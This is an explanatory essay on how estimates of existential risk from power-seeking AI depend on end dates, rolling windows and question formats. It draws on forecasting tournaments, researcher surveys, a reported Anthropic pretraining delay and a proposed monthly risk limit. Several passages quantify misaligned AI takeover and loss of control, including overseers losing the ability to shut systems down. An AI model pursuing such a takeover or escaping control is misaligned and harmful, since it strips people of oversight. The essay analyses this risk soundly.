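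On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which chief executive Dario Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

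Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company postponed one training run and continued its other research, so the delay to dangerous capabilities is probably much shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

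In the earlier example, with arrivals spread evenly up to 2070, delaying every arrival by three days lowers the 2070 estimate by about 0.001 percentage points. A six-week delay would lower it by only 0.013 points. Cutting the conditional risk by a hundredth, from 7.90% to 7.82%, would lower the estimate by 0.05 points, about fifty times the effect of the three-day delay. So almost all the value of such a short delay must come from the safety work done during it.

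*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects focused on alignment. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the six-week delay. The existing Claude models remain available, so any state risk they carry continues.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Lifland's group thinks this would slow progress more than the pretraining delay if the company kept it up. It would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that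 the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about four months. The effects are modest because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

One company's restraint also leaves its competitors free to continue. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway. The scenario uses the same assumed inputs as before, and Gan set the strength of competition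 so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

### How much time would be enough?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They argue that society may need the option to delay development because AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

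Amodei supports slowing AI development but opposes stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland's group doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. It thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. It would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China.

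They disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which Gan says nobody has measured. If Amodei is right, a country with a modest lead could delay for long enough by itself. Gan, again using the AI Futures Project's figures, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A program that takes many years would therefore need an international agreement.

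The same group thinks a US slowdown would reduce the country's lead over China by less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

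In the even-spread example, a one-year delay lowers the estimate for 2070 by 0.11 points, whether or not governments use the year to negotiate such an agreement.

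## What forecasters say when the date changes

Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities for 2070 only, so extending their views to other dates requires assumptions about arrival and lag. In 2022 and 2023, several other groups gave estimates for more than one date, or both with and without a time limit. Comparing two answers shows the effect of the date only if the questions are otherwise the same, and the organizers often also changed the outcome or the kind of AI.

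### Three dates in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to changing only the date. Its 169 participants forecast various disasters and revised their numbers in teams over four stages. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" again means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

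| Median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These answers imply a hazard rate for each period. If p₁ is the probability by one date and p₂ the probability by a date n years later, the yearly rate in between is:

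1 − ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))^(1/n)

The AI experts' catastrophe forecasts give an annual rate of 1 − (0.88/0.95)^(1/50), or 0.15%, between 2050 and 2100. The table gives the rates for every period, with the end of 2022 to the end of 2030 counted as eight years.

| Implied yearly rate | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
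| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups' forecasts imply a higher average yearly risk after 2030 than before it. If the yearly risk had stayed at its rate for the years to 2030, the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 would have been only 0.1%, and the experts' 3.4%. Both groups evidently thought that most of the danger would come from systems that didn't exist yet. One of the two core arguments in the teams' written explanations was about whether such systems would arrive in time.

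After 2050, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls in both groups, which is what we would expect if much of the danger came during a transition that many forecasters thought would be over by then. But the superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction rises nearly fivefold. Some teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach people in remote places. Someone who finds this convincing may think extinction would take more time, or much stronger systems, than a catastrophe would. These rates describe groups rather than individuals, because the forecaster with the median answer for 2050 may not have the median answer for 2100.

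How much the two groups disagree also depends on the date. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers the period to 2070. If the yearly risk is constant between 2050 and 2100, the AI experts' probability of extinction by 2070 is about 1.9%, and the superforecasters' is 0.17%. Carlsmith's estimate is 2.7 times the experts' figure for 2070 and 1.7 times their figure for 2100. Even with the same end date, the estimates are not fully comparable, because only his includes disempowerment without extinction.

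For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer, so these forecasts may partly reflect beliefs about other people's opinions. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth at this task gave lower estimates of extinction risk, 0.002% by 2050 and 0.088% by 2100. Their estimate rises 44-fold between those dates, compared with 13-fold for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar warns that their skill at predicting others' answers may come from belonging to a small community that has often discussed forecasts together. One participant later complained that their subgroup hardly argued.

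### Another century after AGI

In a follow-up survey, 78 of the superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world as deeply as such AI would.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
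| Extinction from AI by 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The questions in the last two rows differ only in the end date. The extra century triples the superforecasters' answer but raises the experts' by only a sixth. The implied hazard rate between 2100 and 2200 is about 0.020% per year for the superforecasters and 0.011% for the experts. The superforecasters therefore put the risk in the 22nd century at about twice the experts' level, even though their total was less than half as high.

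Both patterns could be reasonable. The experts' answers fit a danger that comes soon after AGI and mostly passes by 2100, while the superforecasters' fit a slower process. The experts look six times as worried as the superforecasters if the cutoff is 2100, and a little over twice as worried if it is 2200.

The increase from 0.225% to 1% is harder to interpret. Hadshar attributes it to assuming AGI, but the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question named no cause. The superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%, so if they took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may not have raised their estimate of total extinction risk. But they may well have had AI in mind, since they had just spent months forecasting AI risk.

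The survey also replaced AGI with "transformative AI", whose arrival it defined as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters' medians didn't change. The experts gave 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, so the new definition changed their estimate for 2100 more than adding a century did.

### One percent by 2070 and six percent by 2200

Superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment also estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. Twenty-one of them, including ten with expertise in AI, answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and in May 2023 the company took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. The group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070 and a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by then.

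In separate questions about AGI, the group gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, it gave a 6% chance that loss of control would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying gives the part of the risk by 2200 that comes from AGI arriving before 2070:

0.40 × 6% = 2.4%

This is a lower bound on the total by 2200, because AGI might also arrive after 2070. There is a 20% chance that it arrives between 2070 and 2100, and if it would be equally dangerous then, the figure rises to 3.6%, which still excludes arrivals after 2100.

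Moving the cutoff from 2070 to 2200 appears to raise the risk from 1% to at least 2.4%, but the date may not explain the whole rise because the two questions cover different systems. The group thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith noted that both estimates could be right, since the thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap.

The conditional risk also depends on the choice of threshold. Dividing 1% by the 80% for APS systems gives a conditional risk of 1.25% by 2070, while dividing it by the 40% for AGI gives 2.5%. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, 2.5% is the better figure to compare with the 6%. The 6% for the longer period is 4.8 times the first figure and 2.4 times the second.

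The format of the questions may also have contributed. The group's medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of its stated total. Forecasters may give higher answers to a single question about loss of control, whatever its date, because it doesn't break the risk into steps.

If the date did explain the whole difference between 2.5% and 6%, then 58% of the catastrophes that follow an AGI arrival before 2070 would happen after 2070. Given the group's AGI forecasts, this would require an average of about 35 years between AGI's arrival and the catastrophe.

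### From 2100 to a thousand years

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants read, forecast and argued over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

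The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Doubt about whether powerful AI would arrive explains almost none of the gap between the groups. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's later risk estimate by its probability of such AI gives a risk, conditional on that AI arriving, of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group.

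The groups' forecasts were much closer on a question about the next 1,000 years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's estimate was 167 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but only 1.3 times theirs on this question. This question also covered a much broader set of outcomes, so the later date alone doesn't explain the change in the ratio.

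Separating the two effects requires the skeptics' probability for the broader outcomes by 2100. If their 30% came from a constant hazard rate over the thousand years, that probability would be:

1 − 0.70^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

Broadening the outcome would then multiply the skeptics' estimate by about 23, from 0.12% to 2.7%, and extending the date would multiply it by another 11. The institute reports that the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the period than the concerned group did, but not exactly how evenly. If they gave the broader outcomes only a 0.5% chance by 2100, broadening the outcome would multiply their estimate by 4 and extending the date would multiply it by another 60.

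The two changes together only double the concerned group's estimate, from 20% to 40%. Its members placed most of their probability before 2100, so removing the cutoff would add little to their estimate.

The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics were 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100, so they apparently expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work centuries before it directed events. Some of them argued that causing severe harm would also take strong physical capabilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. The institute says this gap needs more research.

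An estimate for 2070 leaves out almost everything that such a skeptic worries about. But agreement over a thousand years doesn't mean that the skeptics and the concerned group fear the same thing, since the thousand-year estimates cover both extinction and falling well-being. They might leave out a future in which people are content but have no power, though Carlsmith would probably call that an existential catastrophe.

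The groups also won't find out soon who is right. The institute expected that one of the best indicators it found, which resolves in 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' forecasts for 2100.

### Dividing one forecast by another

In 2022, 11 forecasters from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped found, put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI is developed by 2070. Most had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover and from 4% to 98% for catastrophe. Lifland combined these answers by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds.

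An article on the Effective Altruism Forum divided 25% by 38% and concluded that misaligned takeover made up roughly two-thirds of the existential risk from AI. Lifland pointed out that the 38% assumes AGI has arrived, while the 25% includes the possibility that the technology never arrives before 2100. The group had given transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, so he first divided by that:

25% / 81% ≈ 31%

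31% / 38% ≈ 82%

On this calculation, takeover makes up about four-fifths of the risk, and the person who made the error agreed to correct the article. The original division had treated doubt about arrival as evidence for other kinds of catastrophe, such as misuse of AI.

The corrected share is probably still too low, because the 25% covers only the period to 2100, while the 38% has no end date for the catastrophe. The 38% also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which Lifland considered more dangerous than a later arrival. In addition, the group gave AGI, the technology in the 38% question, only a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. Using that figure instead of 81% raises takeover's share to 90%.

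The same numbers give a rough forecast for an earlier end date. Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. If the risk of takeover given AGI is a constant 34% (25% divided by 73%), and there is no lag between AGI and takeover, the risk of takeover by the early 2040s would be about 11%, less than half of the 25%.

### A hundred-year limit

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The group randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Because each person answered only one of these questions, nobody could adjust one answer to fit another.

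| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Adding the hundred-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by about a ninth. Given the spread of answers, chance alone would produce a difference in means this large about one time in ten. The share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in a hundred. The limit probably had a small effect.

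The median is a crude measure of the end date's effect because many people choose round numbers. Someone whose estimate is 5.5% without a time limit and 4.5% with one may well answer 5% both times. The question about control was also narrower than the question about AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. At this level of precision, changes in wording can easily hide an effect of the date.

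In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, uses the hundred-year answers as a lower limit, because researchers who put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years should put it at least that high for all time. Her reasoning is sound, but the equal medians don't imply that researchers expect no danger after the first century.

AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2022, but didn't include the hundred-year version. The medians were 5% for AI advances and 10% for loss of control. It ran another round in 2024, but hadn't published the results when the FAQ appeared.

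Whether the small effect makes sense depends on when the researchers expected dangerous systems to arrive. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. If catastrophe follows soon after that, most of the risk falls within 100 years and the limit should change little. But they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116. If catastrophe can happen only after full automation, and full automation is certain to happen eventually, a hundred-year limit should remove almost half the risk. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts are about 70 years apart.

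Another pair of answers raises more doubt about how carefully respondents considered the conditions. Respondents also assumed that machines able to do every task would exist at some point, and divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. Assuming the technology arrives should usually raise estimates of its risk. Respondents may instead have thought that disempowerment need not be extremely bad, or that weaker AI could cause it. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may also have led them to give more probability to the milder ones.

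### Asking for a probability or for a year

The same survey also tested the effect of dates more directly. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Anyone with a settled forecast should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

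People who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance in 34 years, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance in 17 years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which followed a period of rapid progress.

Carlsmith's first premise asks for a probability by a fixed year, the format that makes arrival seem later. To see how much this might matter, suppose that the chance of arrival is the same each year, starting in 2023, and apply Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9% with no lag:

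| Time until a 50% chance of arrival | Arrival by 2040 | Risk by 2040 | Arrival by 2070 | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 50% | 4.0% | 85% | 6.7% |
| 34 years | 29% | 2.3% | 62% | 4.9% |

The format alone raises the 2070 estimate by more than a third and the 2040 estimate by nearly three-quarters. The effect on Carlsmith's 65% may have been smaller, because the survey's milestone is much harder to reach than APS systems and he consulted several forecasts before choosing his number. A forecaster could test how firm their credence in premise 1 is by answering in both formats and comparing the results.

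The question format can have far larger effects on estimates of very small probabilities. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on which of two ways they were asked. The lower estimates came from people who had seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace knows of no other study that has found this effect, and superforecasters have much more practice with small numbers. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of a figure like 0.0001%, and about the steep rises that start from it.

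### Whether answers respond enough to the date

A later end date should raise a forecaster's risk estimate. The size of the increase depends on when they expect advanced AI to arrive, the lag between its arrival and any harm, and how dangerous late arrivals would be. If the estimate hardly changes, the forecaster may expect any harm to happen early, or may have ignored the date. Comparing risk forecasts with arrival forecasts can help show which.

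Superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe and of AGI follow similar timing. The tournament group put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, with 34% of that risk falling before 2050. Good Judgment's group put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 60%, and a straight line between its forecasts for 2043 and 2070 gives 19% by 2050, or 32% of the total. The two groups may have had few members in common, so the close match is partly luck. But it is also what we would expect if AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived and any catastrophe followed soon after. Only 8% of the tournament group's extinction risk fell before 2050, which would require either a long delay between AGI and extinction or greater danger from AGI that arrives later.

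The AI researchers' answers don't support such a favorable conclusion, because their two forecasts for human-level machines imply such different effects for a hundred-year limit. How the question was asked may also matter. Tournament participants forecast 2030, 2050 and 2100 together, so anyone who wrote the same number three times would have noticed, whereas each AI researcher saw only one version of the question. Carlsmith's reviewers also saw only one date, so we can't tell from their estimates whether they would have answered differently for 2060 or 2080.

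If people tend to neglect the date when they see only one, estimates with different cutoffs may be more comparable than their wording suggests, because respondents were in effect answering the same vague question about whether AI will end in disaster. Adjusting those estimates to a common date would then add an error rather than remove one. The AI Impacts results are consistent with people neglecting the date but don't establish that they do. An experiment to test this would need to randomly assign respondents different dates and ask for their AI timelines.

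Differences in timelines also seem to explain little of the disagreement between people about risk. In a February 2026 survey conducted before a summit on existential risk, the 59 respondents' median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that a linear relationship accounts for about 6% of the variation in their answers.

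### Panels that repeat their questions

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave, panelists returned to a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a ninth wave that covers catastrophes killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI.

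The original version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question was actually what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. After a reader objected, the institute changed the text to match the question.

Asking forecasters the same question again with the same end date can show whether they have become more worried, which a single survey can't. As 2070 approaches, less time remains for a catastrophe, so estimates of the risk by 2070 should fall if nothing else changes. Suppose that Carlsmith's 5.1% is spread evenly over the years from 2025 to 2070, and that by 2030 he has learned only that no catastrophe has happened yet. His estimate should then be about 4.6%, and if he still says 5.1%, he has become more worried.

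## Windows other than a calendar date

A fixed cutoff such as 2070 gets closer every year. Some forecasters avoid this by choosing a different window, meaning a different rule for which period the estimate covers.

### The next hundred years

A rolling window has a fixed length and starts whenever someone asks the question. Ord's 10% estimate, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is for the next hundred years. According to a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, 80,000 Hours in 2017 put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1% to 10%, also over a hundred years.

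A hundred-year window includes most of the arrival dates that forecasters now take seriously, so a ten-year delay in building the systems moves little risk out of it. A short rolling window is more sensitive to timing. If someone is confident that APS systems will arrive in the 2040s, their risk estimate for the next ten years is close to zero today and will rise steeply as the window reaches the 2040s, even if they learn nothing new.

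A rolling estimate can be checked only if people remember when the forecaster made it. Ord's window ends in 2120. Someone who repeats "10% in the next century" in 2026 moves the end date to 2126 without making a new forecast, and if people keep restating the estimate this way, the end date never arrives.

Converting Ord's figure to 2070 requires knowing how he spread the risk over the century. If he spread it evenly, the first fifty years would carry:

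1 − 0.90^(50/100) ≈ 5.1%

This equals Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, but we can learn little from the match. Ord's figure for 2070 could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 10%, depending on how much of the danger he expected before then.

### Given AGI by 2070

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on either of two questions. For the second, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked how likely people are to lose control of an AGI system and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result, conditional on "AGI being developed by 2070". By AGI they meant roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less.

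The question assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which removes doubt about whether it will. The date applies only to the arrival, so if AGI arrived in 2069 and caused a catastrophe in 2090, that catastrophe would count. If AGI first arrived in 2071, the question would not apply.

An earlier contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed, asked nearly the same question. The fund's own answer was 15%, and *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* lists 7% and 35% as the thresholds for a prize. Turning the 15% into an estimate of the risk by 2070 requires the probability that AGI arrives by then and the average lag between arrival and catastrophe. If we use Carlsmith's 65% for arrival, the risk from AGI built by 2070 is 0.65 × 15%, or 9.8%. If arrivals are spread evenly and the mean lag is ten years, 22% of those catastrophes come after 2070, which leaves a 7.6% risk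 of catastrophe by that date.

Contestants had to make the opposite conversion when they used forecasts that included doubt about whether AGI would arrive. This required an estimate of timelines, which the contest question was meant to set aside. One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), started from Metaculus questions that didn't assume AGI by 2070, so it took a probability of more than 65% for that event from Cotra's timelines model. Its final answer was about 6%.

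The answer also depends on timelines in another way, because "by 2070" covers both an arrival next year and one in 2069. In the Metaculus figures given earlier, AGI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives. With those figures, the answer to a question conditional on "AGI by 2060" is 26% under Lifland's 2022 timelines and 32% under the illustrative 2026 timelines. The risk assigned to each arrival year is the same in both cases, and the answers differ only because the timelines give those years different weights.

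Open Philanthropy's contest question was about the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. A catastrophe would settle it, but there was no date at which survival would count as a "no", so nobody could have scored the entries against events. Open Philanthropy judged the essays by whether they influenced its views. The superforecasters at Good Judgment answered a version that ended in 2200, so survival until then would count as a "no".

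### Counting from arrival

Another approach is to start the window when the dangerous systems arrive. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, estimated the risk over the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. For that period, he gave a 20% probability that most humans die and a 46% probability that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future.

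The 46% covers much more than misaligned AI seizing power. Christiano put the probability of such a takeover at 22%, without an end date. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown of the 22%, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that AI builds later. When a reader asked whether those 7 points also fell within ten years, he replied that almost all the takeover probability did, but that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. He asked people to treat all his numbers as having half a significant figure and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

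Christiano's 15 points include takeovers that happen before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete. These takeovers would come before his ten-year window begins, so the window, read literally, would exclude them.

A ten-year window after arrival is easier to convert to a calendar date than most windows. If systems arrive by 2060, all ten years fall before the end of 2070. Suppose that the probability of arrival is 80% by 2060 and 90% by 2070, and that Christiano's 22% assumes arrival and falls entirely within the ten years after it. The risk by 2070 is then between 17.6% (0.80 × 22%) and 19.8% (0.90 × 22%). The exact lag after arrival makes little difference to this result, but it matters whether Christiano's figure assumes that somebody builds the systems, which is unclear from his wording.

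Skipping the conversion causes mistakes. One reader divided Christiano's 20% by his 46% to get an upper limit on the chance of human extinction by 2050 if AI ruins the future. The reader then noticed that powerful AI built in 2045 might cause extinction in 2054, which is within Christiano's ten-year window but after 2050.

Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, chose a much longer window. He gives a 28% chance that, if people produce what he calls "minimal menace AI" by the end of 2070, an existential catastrophe attributable to that system "would follow within the next 100 years". The hundred years presumably begin when people build the system. For a system built in 2065, the window would run to 2165, and an estimate with a 2070 cutoff would cover only the first five years of that window.

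For the end of 2100, Wildeford forecast a 9% chance that a misaligned AI controls the world and a 1% chance that one has killed everyone, or 10% in total. His most likely outcome, at 73%, was a world that looks broadly like today's. He warned that forecasting more than 75 years ahead is very hard. The 28% is higher partly because it is conditional on the dangerous system existing and partly because it covers decades after 2100. It may also include harm that people cause with the system, since "attributable" could be read to cover that.

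People could check estimates of this kind ten or a hundred years after arrival if they agreed on when arrival happened. Agreeing would be harder if arrival were gradual than if it were an event everyone noticed. Delaying arrival doesn't lower these estimates unless the systems become safer, because the window moves with the arrival date.

### No end date

An estimate of the open-ended risk omits no part of the danger. Survival can never prove such an estimate wrong, but it should still change it. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 10% chance that APS systems, once they arrive, will ever cause a catastrophe, with a mean lag of ten years. If twenty years pass after arrival without one, the estimate should fall to:

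(0.10 × e^(−2)) / (0.90 + 0.10 × e^(−2)) ≈ 1.5%

With a mean lag of thirty years, the 10% estimate should fall only to 5.4%. A forecaster who never states a lag can keep the estimate at 10% indefinitely and call each decade without a catastrophe consistent with it.

A similar problem affects the popular term "p(doom)", short for the probability of a disaster caused by AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. They use "p(doom|TAI)" for extinction following the arrival of transformative AI. This second term assumes that arrival and also drops the end date, though the notation shows only the first change. In some of their scenarios, extinction comes long after the takeover, when the AI learns something new or gains a new capability, so it could fall in the 22nd century.

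To convert an open-ended risk estimate into an estimate of the risk by 2070, a forecaster has to subtract the risk after 2070, which the open-ended estimate doesn't specify.

### From a monthly hazard to a longer period

Some recent proposals for regulating AI use months instead of decades. If the hazard rate is h per month, then splitting the month into n equal parts gives a chance of about 1 − h/n of surviving each part. The chance of surviving the whole month is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as the parts get smaller. Over several months the hazards add up to H, which gives the formula already used for Gan's model:

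1 − e^(−H)

At 1% a month, H is 0.12 after a year, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

By the same formula, an open-ended risk can stay below 100% only if the total future hazard, H, is finite. If the hazard stays at any constant level above zero, H grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. An open-ended risk of 10% requires H to be no more than about 0.105. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade adds up to 0.144, which gives an open-ended risk of 13%. If the hazard stayed at 1% a year, the risk would reach 63% after a century.

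### A limit of one percent a month

The AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing AI development include a limit on the existential risk that each company may impose. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring this risk to be less than 1% per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

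The table shows the most risk such a rule would permit, if every company stayed right at the limit:

| Time at the limit | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 16% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 59% |
| 5 years | 45% | 83% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% |

One company at the limit would create as much risk as Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate in just over five months, and three companies would do so in less than two months.

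The group derived its limit of 1% a month per company by assuming three companies and using the 18 months and 40% chance of takeover that Gan's scenario borrows. The 40% corresponds to an H of 0.51, which three companies at 1% a month would reach in 17 months. But companies might have to slow down to meet the limit, which would lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months, the 1% limit would permit a 59% risk, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.57% a month per company. A monthly limit therefore controls the total risk only if the number of months is also limited.

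Lifland's group acknowledges that 1% is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. The group still thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve during a rapid takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would exceed a similar limit about 57-fold without further safety research.

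With such a short window, the estimate depends heavily on which event is dated. A company might lose control of a system in one month, and the deaths might come years later. Assessors who counted only catastrophes completed within the month would miss nearly all the risk. Lifland and colleagues therefore prefer early markers of an irreversible takeover, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data center. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before a billion people had died.

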